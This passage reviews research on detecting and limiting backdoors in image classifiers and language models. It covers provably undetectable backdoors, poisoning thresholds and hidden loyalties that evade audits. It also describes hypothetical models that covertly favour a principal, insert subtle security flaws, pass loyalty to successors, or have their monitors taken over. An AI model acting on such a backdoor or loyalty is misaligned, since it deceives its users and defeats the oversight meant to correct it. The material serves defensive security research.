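Neural Cleanse works if the trigger is small, and BAIT works if the target is a fixed text. Other detectors also depend on assumptions about the attack, and they can miss an attack that breaks those assumptions. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this is unavoidable, because nothing in a dataset separates a planted trigger from a feature that occurs there naturally. (Khaddaj is also the first author of *Small-to-Large Generalization*.)

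### A trigger is also a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet. A classifier trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when a test image contained a hat. The hat therefore works as a trigger, even though every altered picture still shows a cat and is labelled correctly.

A second dataset could contain exactly the same pictures only because people enjoy photographing cats in hats. A detector that examines only the data must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

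Some triggers work without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of a fish can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier research found that antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers likely to label an image "deer". TrojAI's natural trojans are the same kind of weakness.

The argument covers only detectors that know nothing beyond the data. Outside information can settle the question, for example a provenance record showing that one account uploaded all the cats in hats on the same night. Without such information, a detector has to assume something about the attack or about normal data. Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind several defenses:

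| Defense | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the network's internal representation | The two kinds of example overlap |
| Neural Cleanse | The trigger is a small change | The trigger is a large, natural-looking object such as a hat |
| Inverse self-paced learning | Training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
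| Deep Partition Aggregation | Common features are enough for good accuracy | Accuracy depends on features that few examples have |

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They reason that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

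They define strength by how much one more example matters. Let g(k) be the average output of a model on examples with a certain feature when k of its training examples have that feature. The output here measures how strongly the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model a lot with that breed, while one more picture containing sky changes very little. If a backdoor is planted with p examples, the model responds weakly to the trigger when trained on none of them and strongly when trained on all p, so the response must rise steeply somewhere in between.

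The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method estimates the strength of every possible group of examples. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the dataset. For each example z, they then fitted a weight w(i, z) to every training example i, so that adding up the weights of the examples in a given half predicts the output on z. Poisoned examples have high weights for one another, because each one teaches the network to respond to the trigger in the others. The strength of a group G is approximately

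average over z in G of [ mean w(i, z) for i in G − mean w(i, z) for i outside G ]

The defender looks for the group with the highest value. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group consists of exactly the poisoned examples if the weights predict outputs accurately enough and the backdoor is sufficiently stronger than every other feature of the same size.

The proof doesn't cover the program they ran. Finding the best group is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, and the defender doesn't know how large the group is. The program therefore starts from a random group and swaps examples in and out as long as this raises the strength. It does this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, scores examples by how often they end up in the final groups, and usually removes the top 10%.

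Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Defense | Accuracy on triggered images, worst attack to best | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% to 75.6% | 86.2% to 87.1% |
| Activation clustering | 10.8% to 82.8% | 84.8% to 86.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 13.3% to 85.6% | 84.9% to 85.9% |
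| Inverse self-paced learning | 71.3% to 86.2% | 85.9% to 86.5% |
| Strongest feature | 83.1% to 85.1% | 83.4% to 85.1% |

The new method was the most consistent, but inverse self-paced learning did slightly better against six of the eight attacks and kept clean accuracy higher in all of them. It did worse against the two attacks that changed correctly labeled images only by adding the trigger.

### When the backdoor isn't the strongest feature

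The assumption failed at first in one of the eight tests, which used wrong labels and a poisoning rate of 5%. Each random half of the data contained about 1,235 poisoned images, enough for the networks to learn the trigger fully. One more image therefore made no difference, and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. A randomly chosen poisoned image scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 61% of the time, compared with at least 97% in the other seven tests. Training on random subsets of 30% of the data instead of 50% raised the figure to 99%.

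However, the researchers noticed the failure by checking the scores against their list of poisoned images. A real defender has no such list and would have to try several subset sizes, perhaps training another 100,000 networks for each.

Too little poison could cause a similar problem. If an attacker plants 250 documents, a random half of the corpus contains only about 125, which may be too few for the model to begin learning the backdoor. Adding one more would then have almost no effect. In any case, nobody could afford to pretrain 100,000 large language models to check.

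A backdoor can also work well without being the strongest feature. The steep rise in g shows that the backdoor is strong for some number of poisoned examples, but a natural feature may be stronger. Even a clean dataset has a strongest feature, and the program removes 10% of the examples whether or not anyone has poisoned the data.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable, but it assumes an attacker with much more power than one who only poisons training data. In the paper's example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it.

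| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender can examine | The model's answers to any inputs | The weights and the training data |
| Which models it covers | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random features |
| What is infeasible | Finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ | Telling a backdoored model from a clean one |
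| Unproven assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute but hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems, or the planted clique problem, are hard |

"Infeasible" means that no efficient algorithm can do it, although one with unlimited computing time could. Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, and much of modern encryption would fail if one-way functions didn't exist. Fine-tuning may not help either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can build a black-box backdoor that further training leaves unchanged.

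In both results, the attacker controls the training, unlike someone who plants web pages. In the black-box result, the company modifies the model directly. In the white-box result, it runs the agreed training procedure on the bank's own data but tampers with the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor planted by data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in the white-box sense, citing the spectral signatures of Tran and colleagues. But spectral signatures work poorly when poison makes up a tiny share of the data. Their proofs don't establish whether ordinary data poisoning is detectable.

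The white-box proof also doesn't apply to today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof requires a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, and a pretrained model doesn't meet those conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a wider range of models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for language models that no efficient search can activate, even with access to the weights, though an inspector might still be able to tell that someone had altered the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs backdoors for networks with many layers.

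### What poisoned labels can't hide

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data can't get the same cryptographic protection. Suppose the attacker uses a secret rule to decide which inputs count as triggered, and the rule affects training only through the labels (or, for a chatbot, the responses) of m examples. If the trained model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with m examples marked as triggered or not triggered could learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

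Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position, and the other combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied the simple rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. On the complicated rule, both sides' models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

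The weakness of this result is that it gives the defender labeled examples of triggered inputs, which defenders usually lack. Kaneko also tried to obtain such examples from the backdoored model through trigger inversion. This worked when the trigger consisted of up to eight strings that all had to be present, but mostly failed with ten. The search also used the attacker's target response, which a real defender might not know. The proof doesn't cover poisoned examples whose text or images, rather than labels, are tailored to the secret rule.

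### Hard to detect or hard to remove

Even without a proof, defenders may benefit from a conflict between the attacker's aims. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) varied the amount of poison in six attacks on image classifiers and found that more poison made a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

They take advantage of this by repairing models as well as scanning them. The repair changes the model's internal representation of images as much as possible while keeping its accuracy on a small set of trusted images. With trusted data equal to 1% of CIFAR-10 or 2.5% of ImageNet, their defenses stopped every attack they tested and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. They conclude that data poisoning may be less threatening than people believed.

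That conclusion is reasonable for the attacks tested, but those attacks came from earlier work, so they were not designed to withstand the new repair method. In larger models, backdoors were easier to detect but harder to remove. Backdoors were also harder to detect and to remove when the attacker could change the weights directly than when the attacker could only poison data.

Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor in a language model survived post-training when they planted it with 500,000 poisoned documents, but not when they used 250. They didn't measure whether the larger number also made the backdoor easier for a scanner to find.

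### Hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty is a disposition to favour a particular person, company or government, known as the principal, in many different situations and without any fixed cue. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, place it at the far end of a range that runs from political bias through basic backdoors. They think that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for a principal, but that later models may have both.

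They consider basic backdoors feasible today and cite a possible real-world case. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly planted text in public code repositories that ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data and let users bypass the model's safety training. This would be an important exception to the lack of known cases, but their source is an article Pliny co-wrote, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

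Forethought distinguishes loyalties that need a password from those that are always active. It worries mainly about a future in which AI systems do most AI research. A loyal model could then give its successors the same loyalty, until whoever they served had enough capable systems to seize power.

A model with a constant loyalty has no trigger, so string searches and trigger inversion have nothing to recover, and an auditor cannot compare answers with and without one. BAIT needs a fixed target text, but a loyal model would write something different each time. Each answer might look like an ordinary opinion or mistake, so the auditor would have to notice a pattern across many of them.

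Lamerton and Roger tested a narrower loyalty, to one politician, that was meant to appear only with users who held certain extreme views. It appeared in about 70% of test conversations with such users, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations with users who did not hold those views and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

Without the politician's name, auditors who could only talk to the models found nothing with any of five standard techniques, even when they knew which views activated the loyalty. When they did know the name, the best technique worked 17% of the time. Auditors could try many names, but Lamerton and Roger suggest running about 20 automated audits for each combination of principal and activating condition. With 100 possible principals and 50 conditions, that is 100,000 audits.

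Forethought guessed a few months earlier that audits of this kind could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. The new results count against that guess for narrow loyalties. A loyalty that was always active would give auditors many more chances to see it.

### Whether a loyalty needs more poison

A broad disposition may take more poisoned data to teach than a fixed response, which would give defenders more to find. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor in the same way, and it worked every time after about 900 examples. The loyalty took about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. A random check of 1% of the training data would include about nine examples of the simple backdoor but 600 of the loyalty conversations. A language model that read samples of the data found some of those conversations.

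This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The 60,000 conversations included many in which the model correctly refused, and nobody has shown that an attacker would need so many. Language models have also already learned who prominent politicians are and what they want, so further training only has to make the model favor them. Lamerton and Roger warn that harmless-looking data can pass traits from one model to another, in which case reading the data might not reveal the poison. Planting a loyalty plausibly takes more poison, but a single experiment on one loyalty can't establish how much more.

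Forethought still expects defenders to have a strong advantage if they keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, and doubts that auditing finished models will be enough in the long run.

### Limiting what a deployed model can do

Developers who can't be sure a model is clean can try to limit the harm from any backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring deployed models and blocking harmful behaviour, alongside better security and auditing. Forethought suggests that defenders in its proposed experiments should count as successful if they prevent harm, even if they never find the poison.

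Two common security measures can limit the damage from a backdoored agent. Least privilege means giving the agent only the access it needs for its current task. Confirmation means requiring a person to approve risky actions, such as deleting files or sending data to an unfamiliar address. The command that Hu and colleagues planted could do much less damage in an isolated environment without a network connection, and a person asked to approve it might refuse. Neither measure depends on what the trigger looks like or whether the backdoor came from data or from edited weights.

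Goldwasser and colleagues propose another defense that doesn't need detection. The user adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers, so that a very small change to the input can no longer switch the result. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, but too much noise makes the model inaccurate. The method suits images and numbers better than text, where changing one word can change the meaning.

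Limiting an agent's actions does not prevent harm it can do within its permissions. A coding agent, for example, must be able to write code. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical agent that adds subtle security flaws to American software, but no more often than AI-written code normally contains them. A reviewer could approve every change without noticing anything wrong. Limits on actions also do little about biased advice or dangerous information, because the harm is in the text itself.

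Asking people to confirm an agent's actions works only if they read what they approve, which becomes unlikely when the agent asks hundreds of times a day. A second model could check the requests instead, but it may have the same backdoor if it comes from the same training run. Forethought warns that an attacker could use a password to take over the monitoring models too. The problem is hardest to avoid in AI development, where agents may need broad access to code and training data and could use that access to poison the next model.
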